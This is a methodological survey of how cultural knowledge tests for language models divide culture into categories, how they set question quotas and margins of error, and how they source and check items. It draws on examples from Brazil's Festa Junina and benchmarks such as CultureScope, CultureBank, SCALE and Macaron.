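The table shows five elements of the festival classified under three rules. The first rule allows one label per element, and the second allows several. The third replaces the single list with separate fields for the thing, the practice and the language.

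| Element | One label | Several labels | Thing | Practice | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festa Junina | Religious celebration | Religious celebration, entertainment | Bonfire, paper flags | Celebrating three saints in June | Often called "São João" in the Northeast |
| *Quadrilha* | Entertainment | Entertainment, religious celebration | Rural costume | Group dance with a mock wedding | Calls adapted from French |
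| *Canjica* | Food and drink | Food and drink, religious celebration, dialect | Sweet corn dish | Eaten at the June festivities | Means different dishes in Recife and São Paulo |
| Saint Anthony | Anthroponym | Anthroponym, religious celebration | Statue of the saint | Praying to him for a husband or wife | Nicknamed "the matchmaker" |
| "Anarriê" | Dialect (closest match) | Dialect, entertainment | – | Couples move backwards | From French *en arrière* |

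*CultureCLIP* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes training data for a model that matches images with text. The instructions for labelling the data tell a model to choose exactly one of eight categories, or the closest match if none clearly fits. The category definitions make this difficult, because festivals include the foods that go with them, and cuisine includes the role of food in religious practice. In one example, *mantou*, a Chinese steamed bun commonly served at festivals, has only the label "food".

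The advantage is that every element counts once. But a reader looking for questions on celebrations would not find *canjica*, and "anarriê" ends up under dialect although dancers use it all over Brazil. The rule can also exclude elements that fall between two categories, because before sorting, Huang and colleagues discard any concept collected from Wikipedia that does not clearly belong to one of the eight.

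Giving an element **several labels** preserves its connections to other categories, which can be essential to its meaning. *Crossroads of Continents* (2024), which extracts cultural objects from images, describes the lion dance by reference to the Lunar New Year and the dirndl by reference to Oktoberfest. Labels for both the object and the festival would record these connections.

Overlap makes scoring difficult. Suppose a test has one question on each of the five elements above, and a model gets only *canjica* and "anarriê" wrong, so it answers 60% of the questions correctly. If each element has only one label, the model scores 100% on religious celebrations, based on a single question. If elements can have several labels, that category has four questions and the model scores 75%, which is a fairer measure of how well it knows the festival.

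But the five questions now have eleven labels. Adding up the category scores gives six correct out of eleven, or 55%, because the mistake about *canjica* counts three times. A test maker can fix this by dividing each question's weight equally among its labels, which brings the total back to 60%.

With separate fields, the test maker describes an element in up to three ways and writes a question for each. For *canjica* in Recife, they might ask what it consists of, when people traditionally eat it and what people in São Paulo call it. A model that knows the recipe but not the regional names would get the first question right and the last one wrong. A single score for food would not show this difference.

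Brazilian laws also name parts of the festival. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 14.555, de 25 de abril de 2023* (2023), as amended in 2024, recognises both the June festivals and the *quadrilhas* as expressions of national culture. The Assembleia Legislativa do Piauí's *Lei nº 8261, de 21 de dezembro de 2023* (2023) protects the festivities of the town of São João do Piauí and lists dances, traditional music, crafts and typical food among their parts. "São João" can therefore mean a saint, a festival or a place.

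Fields have drawbacks too. Some remain empty, and a dance or a festival is hardly a "thing". Fields also divide the questions into smaller groups. If 360 questions are spread evenly over twelve categories and three fields, each group has only ten, too few for a reliable score. A test that reports scores by category would probably do best to give each question one label, chosen by a published rule, and use fields as extra information about the element. Several labels per question are more useful for searching a collection than for scoring answers.

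### Two tests for the list as a whole

Some cultural elements fit more than one of the twelve categories, and others fit none, so the categories are neither mutually exclusive nor jointly exhaustive.

Some overlaps come from loose wording and disappear with tighter definitions, as with dinners and schools, but others remain. Northeastern *canjica* is a food, part of a celebration and a regional word, however carefully someone defines those categories. A test maker can still assign one label by fixing an order of priority, as Amalyy and Labatut do when they prefer organisations to places. Because the order is partly arbitrary, readers need to know it before they compare scores between categories. Test makers also need to measure whether two people would apply it in the same way.

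The gaps are harder to repair, because an order of priority can only choose among categories that exist. The list has no suitable place for a prayer to Saint Anthony, the Sefrou cherry festival or the idiom "vai dançar", and it lacks categories for clothing, gestures and values. An "other" category would make any list exhaustive, but its score would be almost impossible to interpret. In Amalvy and Labatut's scheme, the miscellaneous category holds festivals, dishes, sports and languages, along with named swords and storms. That does little harm in a study mainly about the characters in novels, but it would put much of the content of a cultural knowledge test into a single category.

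## How else has culture been divided for testing?

To fill gaps in the twelve-category list, a test maker can look at other divisions of culture. Anthropologists, linguists, heritage officials and AI researchers have all drawn up their own. These lists differ mainly because they were made for different purposes, and only some were made with language models in mind.

### Lists made for other purposes

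A team at Yale University prepared the oldest of these lists in 1938 for a project called the Cross-Cultural Survey. Its third edition, Murdock's *Outline of cultural materials* (1950), filled 162 pages. The list serves as an index to ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of how a people lives. Each subject has a three-digit code, and indexers mark the paragraphs of an ethnography with the codes that apply. A researcher who wants to know how different societies measure land can look up 804, weights and measures, to find the relevant passages.

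An index needs a place for anything an ethnographer might have written down, so the outline covers hundreds of subjects, including place names, personal names, transport and education. A code that matches few paragraphs does no harm in an index, but in a test someone has to write questions for it.

Adilazuarda and colleagues sorted research on language models using 21 areas of meaning from a study of vocabulary, *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020). Thompson and colleagues examined whether words that dictionaries treat as equivalents have the same meaning, using 1,010 concepts in 41 languages. For each word, they found the closest neighbours in meaning, based on the contexts in which words appear on Wikipedia, and then checked whether the translations of those neighbours were equally close to its translation.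 For example, English "beautiful" is close to "colourful" and "love", but French "beau" is much less close to the French words for these, so the pair aligns poorly.

To compare subjects, they grouped the concepts by the chapters of the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, which gave 21 semantic domains. The domains about nature and the body are animals, agriculture and vegetation, the physical world, the body, and sense perception. Those about daily and social life are food and drink, clothing and grooming, the house, kinship, possession, social and political relations, basic actions and technology, and the modern world. The more abstract domains are time, quantity, motion, spatial relations, cognition, emotions and values, speech and language, and function words.

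Thompson and colleagues chose words that translate easily. They were not studying words that some languages lack, such as their examples "fjord" and "sabbath". Espindola instead looked for terms that were hard to translate. A test maker can therefore borrow Thompson's 21 headings, but most of the words under them are unsuitable for questions about a particular culture.

The study offers some evidence about which domains vary with culture. Speakers with similar cultures tended to have more similar word meanings, and this link was strongest for food and drink (a correlation of 0.29), time (0.27), animals (0.26) and the body (0.23). It was weakest for motion, basic actions, emotion and cognition, where it was not statistically significant. This gives some support to using food as a proxy and suggests that two neglected domains, time and the body, deserve more attention. The evidence is less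 informative about emotions and values, because two peoples may use the word "anger" in the same way and still disagree about when a person should show it.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for culture, divides culture in order to protect it. It recognises five domains of intangible heritage:

- oral traditions and expressions
- performing arts
- social practices, rituals and festive events
- knowledge and practices concerning nature and the universe
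- traditional craftsmanship

AI researchers have begun to use these heritage domains. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a survey of people around the world, combines them with headings from UNESCO's thesaurus, including books and press, audiovisual media, and sports and recreation. A folk remedy or a weaving technique fits the heritage domains but not the twelve-category list. However, the domains cover what people want to pass on, so a tax office or a bus route would rarely qualify.

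UNESCO also maintains a Framework for Cultural Statistics to help governments measure culture in comparable ways. Slides by Lydia Deloumeaux of UNESCO explain that the 2009 version needed revising partly because it gave too little guidance on intangible heritage and predated the current wave of AI. An expert group worked on the revision, which included a global consultation. IFACCA's *2025 UNESCO Framework for Cultural Statistics (FCS)* (2025) reports that UNESCO launched the new version at a conference in Barcelona in September 2025. Consultation on this scale gives the categories some legitimacy, but they will lag behind changes in everyday life.

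### Schemes that start from a theory of culture

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) draws on anthropology to sort research on language technology. It follows writers who place culture partly in people's ideas and partly in their dealings with one another, and adds language as a link between the two. The resulting taxonomy has three branches and eleven elements.

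| Branch | Element | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideational | Concepts | Ratatouille, Diwali |
| | Knowledge | Local farming methods |
| | Values | Standards of beauty |
| | Norms and morals | Obedience to parents |
| | Artifacts | Art, poetry |
| Linguistic | Dialects | African American English |
| | Styles, registers and genres | Formality, slang, folk tales |
| Social | Relationship | Father and son, colleagues |
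| | Context | A wedding, a gesture, a history of colonisation |
| | Communicative goals | Apologising, persuading |
| | Demographics | Income, education, nationality |

This scheme counts artifacts as ideas because language technology deals with poems and films, not physical buildings or tools. Liu and colleagues sorted 127 papers into the scheme and found that few covered its linguistic and social branches. Their overview of datasets lists 23 papers on bias, which they treat as part of values, and three on communicative goals.

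The social branch covers things that the twelve categories miss, such as the relationship, setting and goal involved in helping a Japanese user apologise to an older colleague. However, the eleven elements are too broad for writing factual questions. They group food with religious celebrations, since ratatouille and Diwali are both concepts. One dish can also belong to two elements. Tofu pudding is a concept, but the fact that people usually eat it sweet in southern China and salty in the north counts as knowledge.

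Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, stay closer to the things a question might mention. Their "Vocabulary of Culture" follows an old division in social science between what people make, what they do and what they think. Under these three domains they place thirteen topics:

- **cultural production:** fashion or style, cuisines, architectural spaces, performance and art
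- **behaviour and practices:** rituals and social practices, events, sports
- **knowledge and values:** values, norms, history, important figures, communication, beliefs

Most topics have several facets. Events, for instance, include weddings, funerals, festivals and holidays.

The Google Research team collected cultural elements from well-known evaluation sets, grouped them, and used a language model to suggest further subcategories. Separately, they read anthropology, sociology and linguistics to see how those fields divide culture. They then reconciled the two lists, and some of the authors, from different disciplines, reviewed the result. A subject that nobody tests is unlikely to appear on a list drawn from existing tests. The reading could have filled such gaps, but transport and measuring systems are still missing. Dev and colleagues describe their list as illustrative and not exhaustive.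 They built it mainly with regional cultures in mind, though they expect it to work for religious or linguistic groups.

The framework separates the subject of a question from the ability it tests. The first ability is cultural sensing, which means noticing that a question depends on culture. The second is scoping, which means working out which culture is relevant. The third is fluency, which means giving a suitable answer, and it requires accurate knowledge, attention to variety within a culture, and a fitting tone.

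All these abilities can apply to the same topic, so a list of topic categories doesn't show which ability a question tests. "Is it polite to leave food on my plate?" is about food and manners, but a good answer starts by recognising that it depends on the country. To answer "Describe a typical breakfast in India" well, a model must know the dishes and also indicate that breakfast differs between the north (often *paratha*, a flatbread) and the south (often *idli* or *dosa*, made from fermented batter).

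*CultureScope* is far more detailed. Specialists in cultural studies designed its scheme, inspired by the "cultural iceberg", an image associated with the anthropologist Edward Hall in which visible customs rest on hidden assumptions. The scheme's three layers are institutional norms, behavioural patterns, and core values and social structures. Below them are five categories, 18 topics and 140 dimensions. A dimension can be as narrow as "parking regulations", "shoe etiquette during a visit" or "eating with the right hand".

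Each dimension becomes a search term. For example, the dimension on celebrating festivals becomes the query "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture". The language model GPT-4o extracts cultural facts from the web pages that Google returns, and a model then writes questions from those facts. This process produced about 44,100 questions on Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, in English and the local languages.

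The searches follow the scheme, so its proportions carry over into the test. Some 49 of the 140 dimensions are about etiquette, including 18 on business meetings, and another 11 are about financial markets. Religion has one dimension and religious holidays have another. The makers found that the facts they collected were distributed across the scheme in much the same way in every language, and took this as a sign that cultural material is fairly evenly distributed on the internet. A simpler explanation is that searching for every dimension in the same way returns roughly the same amount of text for each. If the scheme had included 18 dimensions on prayer, the searches would probably have found plenty of text about prayer.

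### Who does what to whom

The schemes so far sort cultural elements by subject. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead divides each entry into eleven fields: the cultural group, the context, the goal, the actor, the recipient, the relation between them, the actor's behaviour, the recipient's behaviour, any other description, the topic, and the level of agreement. The custom of not tipping in Japan, for example, would have "Japanese" as the group, "customers" as the actor, "service staff" as the recipient and "do not tip" as the actor's behaviour.

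The fields come from earlier research on social norms and on the social side of language, but the contents come from social media. Shi and colleagues collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". A small model picked out the comments about culture, and a larger one filled in the fields, with an accuracy of 82% on a hand-checked sample. The researchers then grouped comments that described the same behaviour, discarded groups with fewer than five comments, and had another model summarise the rest. This left 11,754 entries, and the same method produced 11,236 more from Reddit.

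The fields suit customs well. They separate details that a single label would merge, such as whether a rule applies to guests or hosts, and the groups can be as specific as "Californian" or "international student". The agreement field is unusual because it records that people within a culture differ. A value of 0.6 means that 60% of the comments in a group agreed, not 60% of the population. The comments are in English and mostly about culture shock, so they over-represent things that strike someone as strange. Locals may never mention a habit they all take for granted.

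Names don't fit well into fields for actors and behaviour. Madureira, the Rio district in *City of God*, is neither, so a fact about it would have to go under "other description", where Shi and colleagues put Bangkok's reputation for chaotic traffic. So would a fact about a unit of measurement or a character from a novel. These fields are therefore a useful addition to a list of categories, but they can't replace it.

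### How the twelve categories match other schemes

The table compares the categories of Espindola and Vasconcellos with three schemes that name concrete subjects. "Partly" marks a heading that covers only some of the category, and a dash means there is no real counterpart.

| Category | Thompson and colleagues | *CultureScope* | Dev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toponyms | – | Main regions, famous river | Partly: landmarks, neighbourhoods |
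| Anthroponyms | – | Naming customs, origin and significance of names | Partly: important figures |
| Forms of entertainment | – | Art and entertainment | Performance and art, sports |
| Means of transportation | Partly: motion, modern world | Partly: transportation rules, travel habits | – |
| Fictional characters | – | – | Partly: literature, folklore, mythology |
| Legal system | Partly: social and political relations | Partly: traffic and financial rules | Laws and regulations |
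| Local institutions | Partly: social and political relations | – | Partly: schools, markets and religious spaces |
| Measuring system | Partly: quantity | Measurement units | – |
| Food and drink | Food and drink | Eating habits, alcohol, pork, table manners | Cuisines |
| Scholastic references | Partly: cognition | Education and knowledge | Partly: schools |
| Religious celebrations | – | Religious holidays, festivals | Festivals, religious holidays |
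| Dialect | Partly: speech and language | – | Dialects |

Food and drink is the only category with a clear counterpart in all three schemes, and even there the schemes would lead to different questions. "Cuisines" suggests questions about dishes, while half a dozen of the dimensions in *CultureScope* concern behaviour at the table, such as whether a guest should leave some food.

*CultureScope* has a topic for **measuring systems**, which covers calendars as well as units. Thompson and colleagues have a domain for quantity, but it mainly contains numbers and words such as "many". They set aside words like *ping*, a Taiwanese unit with no equivalent in most languages. Dev and colleagues have no heading for measurement or **transport**, the same two categories that Karmim and colleagues dropped when they made LatamQA. In *CultureScope*, transport mostly means the rules of the road, so a question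 about the Corcel, a Ford that Brazilians drove in the 1970s, would not fit.

**Scholastic references** have no obvious place in the list by Dev and colleagues. The list mentions schools, but under architectural spaces, next to parks and markets, and that category doesn't cover questions such as whether a grade average of 2.3 is strong or weak. *CultureScope* comes closer, with teaching practices, relations between teachers and students, and the choice of a degree or career.

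All three schemes have a heading for values, which the twelve categories lack. Clothing, which Newmark included, is a topic in Dev and colleagues' scheme and a domain in Thompson and colleagues', and *CultureScope* touches on it through dress codes. Kinship and family appear in two of the three. Only Dev and colleagues' scheme has separate topics for history and architecture, and only Thompson and colleagues' has domains for animals and the body. The twelve-category list is strongest on names and characters, which matter in film dialogue but get little or no attention in the other schemes.

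These mismatches make it risky to compare results across tests. If a model scores 80% on "education" in one evaluation set and 60% on "scholastic references" in another, the scores may differ because the two categories cover different things.

### Short lists and deep hierarchies

A short, flat list of categories is easy to reuse across languages. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek et al., 2025) describes a Polish evaluation set with 600 handwritten questions in six categories: history, geography, culture and tradition, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary. The same categories would also work for Hungarian or Slovenian, and the results would be roughly comparable, though "culture and tradition" is so broad that two teams could fill it with quite different questions.

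Broad headings also hide gaps. A team could write 100 questions about food, all on the ingredients of famous dishes, and report a score for food and drink without noticing that it had asked nothing about mealtimes or manners. A hierarchy with separate entries for seating, serving and leaving food would make the omission obvious. But a hierarchy reveals gaps only in topics its makers thought to include, so even a long one can miss some. *CultureScope* has 140 dimensions, compared with the 6 to 30 it lists for each of four other evaluation sets, yet the 140 do not include dialects or fictional characters.

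Fine divisions also make scores less certain. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those that could be asked, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that gets 80% right, this comes to about 8 percentage points with 100 questions and 23 points with 12. With four questions the formula is not very useful, because the only possible scores are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

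Automatic question writing can produce enough questions for even a deep hierarchy. *CultureScope* has about 11,000 questions for each pairing of a culture with a language, or nearly 80 per dimension. But the accuracies it reports for its five categories are consistent with a much smaller sample of 560 questions, four per dimension. Scores for social relationships, for example, include 95.8%, 93.8% and 89.6%, which match 46, 45 and 43 correct answers out of 48. *CultureScope* also reports that nearly all models did well on questions about religion in Spanish and poorly in English. If that result comes from the same sample, it is based on only four questions in each language.

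Asking the same number of questions about each dimension also determines how much each subject counts towards the total score. In a sample built this way, etiquette makes up 35% of the score and religion less than 1%. Dev and colleagues suggest weighting the parts of a test according to its purpose. A team building an assistant for business travellers could then keep the emphasis on meetings, while a team building one for schools could reduce it.

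A test maker can write questions for narrow categories and report scores only for broader ones. The 140 dimensions could serve as a checklist for writing questions, with scores given only for the larger groups. In the 560-question sample, the 49 dimensions on etiquette have 196 questions in total, enough for a margin of error of about 6 points at 80% accuracy. The single dimension on religion would need many more questions or a place in a larger group. The same approach would work for the twelve categories. For example, a test maker could use a checklist of dishes, ingredients, mealtimes and manners to write the "food and drink" questions, then report one score for the category.

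## How is a list of categories turned into a set of test questions?

Test makers choose which cultures to cover and make a grid of cultures and categories. They decide how many questions to write for each cell, find cultural elements that belong in it, write the questions and ask local people to check them. Then they choose how to average the results. Two teams that start with the same categories can rank models differently because they make different choices at these steps.

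### The grid of cultures and categories

Most test makers divide cultures by country or language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a test of ten cultures, labelled by language and chosen to include every continent and a range of languages. Language labels are convenient, but one such as "Spanish" would cover both Madrid and Lima. Country labels have a similar weakness. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) present SCALE, a collection of cultural elements from 29 countries in 20 languages. They gave each country one main language, such as Hindi for India and English for Nigeria, and acknowledge that this hides much of the diversity in both.

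Twelve categories and twenty countries make a grid of 240 cells, such as food in Ghana or dialect in Peru. A grid also makes gaps in existing tests easy to spot. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used one to survey the field, sorting 277 cultural evaluation sets by 19 world regions and 14 categories. The categories were those of Liu and colleagues, with values split into four. Of the 266 cells, 56 (21%) had no evaluation set. The Caribbean had none in 11 of the 14 categories, Central America in 10 and Central Asia in 7. Ten regions had none for communicative goals, such as apologising or persuading.

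The true gaps are probably larger, because a single evaluation set with a handful of questions is enough to fill a cell. More gaps also appeared when Al Ghussin and colleagues paired each language with individual countries, which left about 72% of the cells without an evaluation set. Many of these pairings are marginal, such as a language with a few websites in a distant country, but some are not. British English had no evaluation set in 8 of the 14 categories, and Bosnian in Bosnia and Herzegovina had none specific to the region. All these counts are approximate, because the two people who labelled the evaluation sets often chose different categories. On average, only 43% of the labels used by either person were used by both.

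### How many questions each cell needs

A quota fixes the number of questions in a cell before anyone writes them. Without quotas, the numbers depend on who contributes and what is easy to find. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examines SimpleQA, OpenAI's 4,326-question test of factual knowledge. About 117 of the questions (2.70%) come from one contributor's interest in Colombian founding dates. Someone counting questions by country would conclude that the test covers Colombia well, even though these questions cover one narrow topic.

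LatamQA, the Latin American set that Karmim and colleagues built, has no quotas either. It has 6,075 entries for Brazil, in Portuguese, and 180 for Honduras. Population explains only part of the difference, because Uruguay has about a third as many people as Honduras but 991 entries. If the Honduran entries were spread evenly over the set's ten categories, each category would have 18.

The quota also determines the margin of error. If a model answers 70% of 50 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 13 percentage points either way. So its accuracy on all the questions the makers could have drawn in the same way might be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The table gives the margin for other numbers of questions at the same score.

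| Questions in the cell | 95% margin at a score of 70% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±28 points |
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many questions. For the grid of 240 cells, a quota of 50 questions per cell means 12,000 questions, and a quota of 200 means 48,000.

Comparing two cells is even harder, because both scores are uncertain. If a model scores 70% on Brazilian food and 55% on Nigerian food, with 50 questions each, the difference is 15 points, but the 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so the model may know both equally well. With 240 cells, about 12 of the 95% ranges will miss the true value by chance, so a single surprising cell is weak evidence about what the model knows.

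In small cells, even these margins are too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% range contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. The formula fails most visibly when a model gets everything right. For ten correct answers out of ten, it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which runs from 72% to 100% for the same score.

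The formula also assumes that each question provides separate evidence, but ten questions about one festival do not, because a model that lacks information about the festival will probably miss most of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that accounting for groups of related questions can make the margin more than three times as wide. A quota of 50 food questions should therefore cover close to 50 different foods or customs.

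Adding questions reduces only the effect of chance. If all 50 questions about Ghanaian food come from tourist guides, another 150 from the same guides would narrow the margin of error without making the test more representative.

### Three ways to find cultural elements

Stepanyan and colleagues used three methods to build SCALE, which makes the methods easier to compare. They collected entries from Wikidata, asked a language model for more, then consulted people in some of the countries. SCALE lists named things, such as the kimono under Japanese clothing or *lavash* under Armenian cuisine, so someone who wants a test still has to write the questions.

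| Method | Extent in SCALE | What it finds most easily | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a database | 29 countries, 7 categories | Landmarks, historical events, famous people | Everyday life, rural areas, countries with few editors |
| Generation by a model | 29 countries, 7 categories | Things that people often write about | Whatever the model does not know; invented or misplaced items |
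| Collection from communities | 9 countries, 3 categories | Regional dishes, clothing and festivals | Places and groups that nobody had the money or contacts to include |

**Retrieval** from an existing database takes the least work. Wikidata is a free, volunteer-edited database that stores facts as links between items. A program can start from "traditional costume", follow the links labelled "instance of" and collect every costume that Wikidata connects with Ethiopia.

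Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the data in SCALE. Stepanyan and colleagues attribute this to databases documenting them better than food and clothing. Their search probably contributed too, because it looked for nearly forty types of landmark, including skyscrapers, nightclubs and lighthouses, but only four types of food. Changing the list of types could produce a different balance.

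Wikidata has large gaps. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) analysed its entries on 6.5 million people from August 2026. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of the recorded citizenships but 14% of the world's population. Of the birthplaces Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with a global figure of 27.4%, though this may be partly because many villages lack map coordinates in the database. About 88% of the entries had a description in English, 8.4% in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili.

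These figures are for people, so they bear most directly on categories such as personal names and sport. Art entries show a similar imbalance. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites an analysis in which Western artists had about four times as many recorded facts as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western artworks. Even when a non-Western element is in the database, its entry may contain too little information to write a question about it.

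Karmim and colleagues started instead from Wikipedia headings such as "Cultura de Chile", and their program followed the subheadings down five levels. A sociologist removed headings that were too general, such as one for the Spanish language, or irrelevant, such as lists of a school's former pupils. This left 154,000 articles, and further filters reduced them to about 26,000.

A language model can generate elements that a database lacks. For each pair of country and category, Stepanyan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the items already found on Wikidata and asked for 30 others. They did this ten times, adding the new items to the list each time, which produced up to 300 candidates per pair.

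The researchers could not have people check every candidate, so they ranked the candidates by how often they appeared in web searches and sent the least popular 30% to local annotators. They expected invented items to be rare in searches. But this would not catch a real, popular item that the model had assigned to the wrong country. If the model listed paella as a Portuguese dish, for example, paella's popularity would keep it out of the check.

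Models may also overgeneralise about a culture, although a small check suggests that this is not always a serious problem. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two native speakers assessed 30 model-generated statements about weddings and death in Egypt, China, Indonesia and Japan. For most countries and languages, they judged most of the statements free of stereotypes and sweeping claims.

A test written by a language model can favour that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write texts for a translation test, translate one another's texts and mark the results. On average, each model ranked itself first on its own test. The bias was smaller when a separate program did the marking. The models also wrote less varied texts than people did. In Aymara and Bemba, languages with little written material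 online, 22.3% of the texts from Google's model contained heavy repetition.

Translation is a different task, so the size of the bias may not carry over to cultural knowledge. A more direct reason to expect a bias is that a model can only suggest elements it has encountered. A test made from its suggestions leaves out any it has not encountered, so the model's score on that test will be too high.

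**Collection from communities** can find elements that other methods miss. Stepanyan and colleagues asked people in Brazil, Germany, Ghana, Japan, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States about food, clothing and festivals, the categories where the other methods had found the fewest elements. This added about 200 new elements per category.

Collecting the data is slow and depends on personal contacts. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes how World Wide Dishes, a food dataset, relied on "community ambassadors" to find contributors. One contributor asked parents and friends which utensils people use for certain dishes and when they eat them. Families proved more reliable than other contacts, and some ambassadors timed their work around cultural events so they could record dishes as people served them. Such a dataset will cover the ambassadors' own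 communities best.

The methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them, as SCALE does. A test maker with a small budget could take landmarks and public institutions from a database and reserve community work for food, dialect and everyday religion. It would also help to record which method produced each element. If the tested model does much better on elements that a language model suggested than on those that local people suggested, its overall score probably overstates its knowledge of the culture.

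### Writing the questions and checking them

A writer can ask different questions about the same element, such as where people eat *memela*, a Mexican dish, what it consists of or when they serve it. For LatamQA, Karmim and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to choose what to ask. They tried instructions with five definitions of culture, and a sociologist picked the version that produced the clearest and most relevant questions.

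The same model wrote three wrong answers for each question. Its instructions suggested making these hard to eliminate by using another name or place from the article, or a related tradition from the same region. Two experts rated 98 of a sample of 100 questions as culturally relevant. A check of 100 answers against their articles found none that the model had invented.

If 3% of all the answers were wrong, or roughly 700, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The check also didn't catch every problem with wording. One published example, a question about the origin of the music style *cumbia*, includes the phrase "according to the article", although the test doesn't provide an article.

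Native speakers wrote the test questions for Chen and colleagues. Each question needed at least one authoritative source, and inspectors who knew the language and subject returned faulty questions with notes for revision. The writers could also try questions on commercial models to judge their difficulty. If they kept mainly the questions that those models got wrong, the test would be harder than a random sample of questions about the culture, and hardest for those models.

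People do not always agree on whether a question is good. In *TALES* (2025), a model generated questions from errors in stories about India. Among the people who reviewed the questions, 85.2% agreed that they were valid, 77.5% that they contained a cultural element and 82.2% that the answers were correct.

The rule for settling disagreements between annotators affects which items end up in the test. In SCALE, three annotators looked at each item in the check, and a single "yes" was enough to keep it. If a regional dish is familiar to 30% of the people in a country, at least one of three annotators will recognise it 66% of the time, but a majority will do so only 22% of the time. The lenient rule therefore keeps more regional items, but it also lets in more mistakes. If each annotator has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an item from another culture, the item gets through 27% of the time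 under the lenient rule and 3% under a majority rule.

A repository of elements can use a lenient rule because a doubtful entry does little harm. A test question needs one correct answer, so it needs a stricter rule and, if possible, more checkers. CulturalBench, another evaluation set, has five checkers per question.

### Macaron: varying the subject and the reasoning separately

Two questions in the same category can require different kinds of thinking. A model needs one fact to answer which dish people eat at a festival, but it needs four facts and a count to answer how many of four dishes contain pork. If a test has mostly simple questions about festivals and mostly counting questions about food, models will appear to know less about food.

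*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation set designed to separate a question's cultural subject from the reasoning it requires. The set uses 100 templates, which are questions with blanks for details such as a country, a person or a dish. Each template has labels for its subject and its type of reasoning. The subject labels cover 22 cultural aspects, including food, naming, transport, funerals, and objects and units. The seven types of reasoning are mathematical, commonsense, causal, temporal, logical, spatial and multi-hop (combining two or more steps). A template can have more than one label of each kind.

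For each of 20 countries, two native speakers filled in the templates in English and then translated the results into the local language. They were told to avoid stereotypes and obscure trivia, take the wrong options from the same culture, and skip templates that did not fit. They received $9 for every ten templates, or about $1,800 in fees for the whole set.

The test set has 1,977 scenarios, about 100 per country, in 20 languages and dialects. Each scenario appears as a multiple-choice question, a true statement and a false statement, all in both English and the local language, which makes six versions and 11,862 questions in total. The versions of a scenario depend on the same knowledge, so the set's statistical precision is closer to that of a test with 1,977 questions.

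Three other native speakers per country then answered every multiple-choice question in the local language. All three chose the same answer 90.9% of the time on average, ranging from 87.0% in South Africa to 94.8% in China. When their answers conflicted with the official answer, the makers discussed the question with them and corrected the official answer if necessary.

Elsetohy and colleagues tested 21 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average accuracy for three groups. "Thinking" models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download.

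| Group | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, local language | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, thinking | 82.4% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Closed models, standard | 78.1% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| Open-weight models | 60.4% | 53.6% | 58.0% |

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in thinking mode, averaged 86.5%. The groups contain different models, so the table does not isolate the effect of thinking. In the three models tested both with and without thinking, it raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 2.6 points and that of DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by 6.5, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.5.

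The difference between languages is the most reliable result, because both language versions of a question describe the same scenario. On multiple choice, open-weight models scored 6.8 points lower when the question was in the local language, and the thinking models scored 1.3 points lower. The gaps were largest in languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu. A low score in one of these languages may therefore reflect difficulty with the language as well as a lack of cultural knowledge.

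Scoring the true and false statements one at a time can overstate what a model knows. On average, models judged 65.8% of the statements correctly, but they judged both statements about a scenario correctly only 36.6% of the time. For open-weight models, the figures were 56.6% and 18.2%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so the open-weight models often gave the same verdict on a claim and its alternative.

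Mathematical reasoning was the hardest question type for 20 of the 21 models. The five hardest templates are all "how many" questions, such as how many of four gifts would suit a wedding. The lowest average, 35.8%, was for counting the provinces smaller than a given one. That question tests geography and arithmetic more than culture, since the answer does not depend on anything people do or believe.

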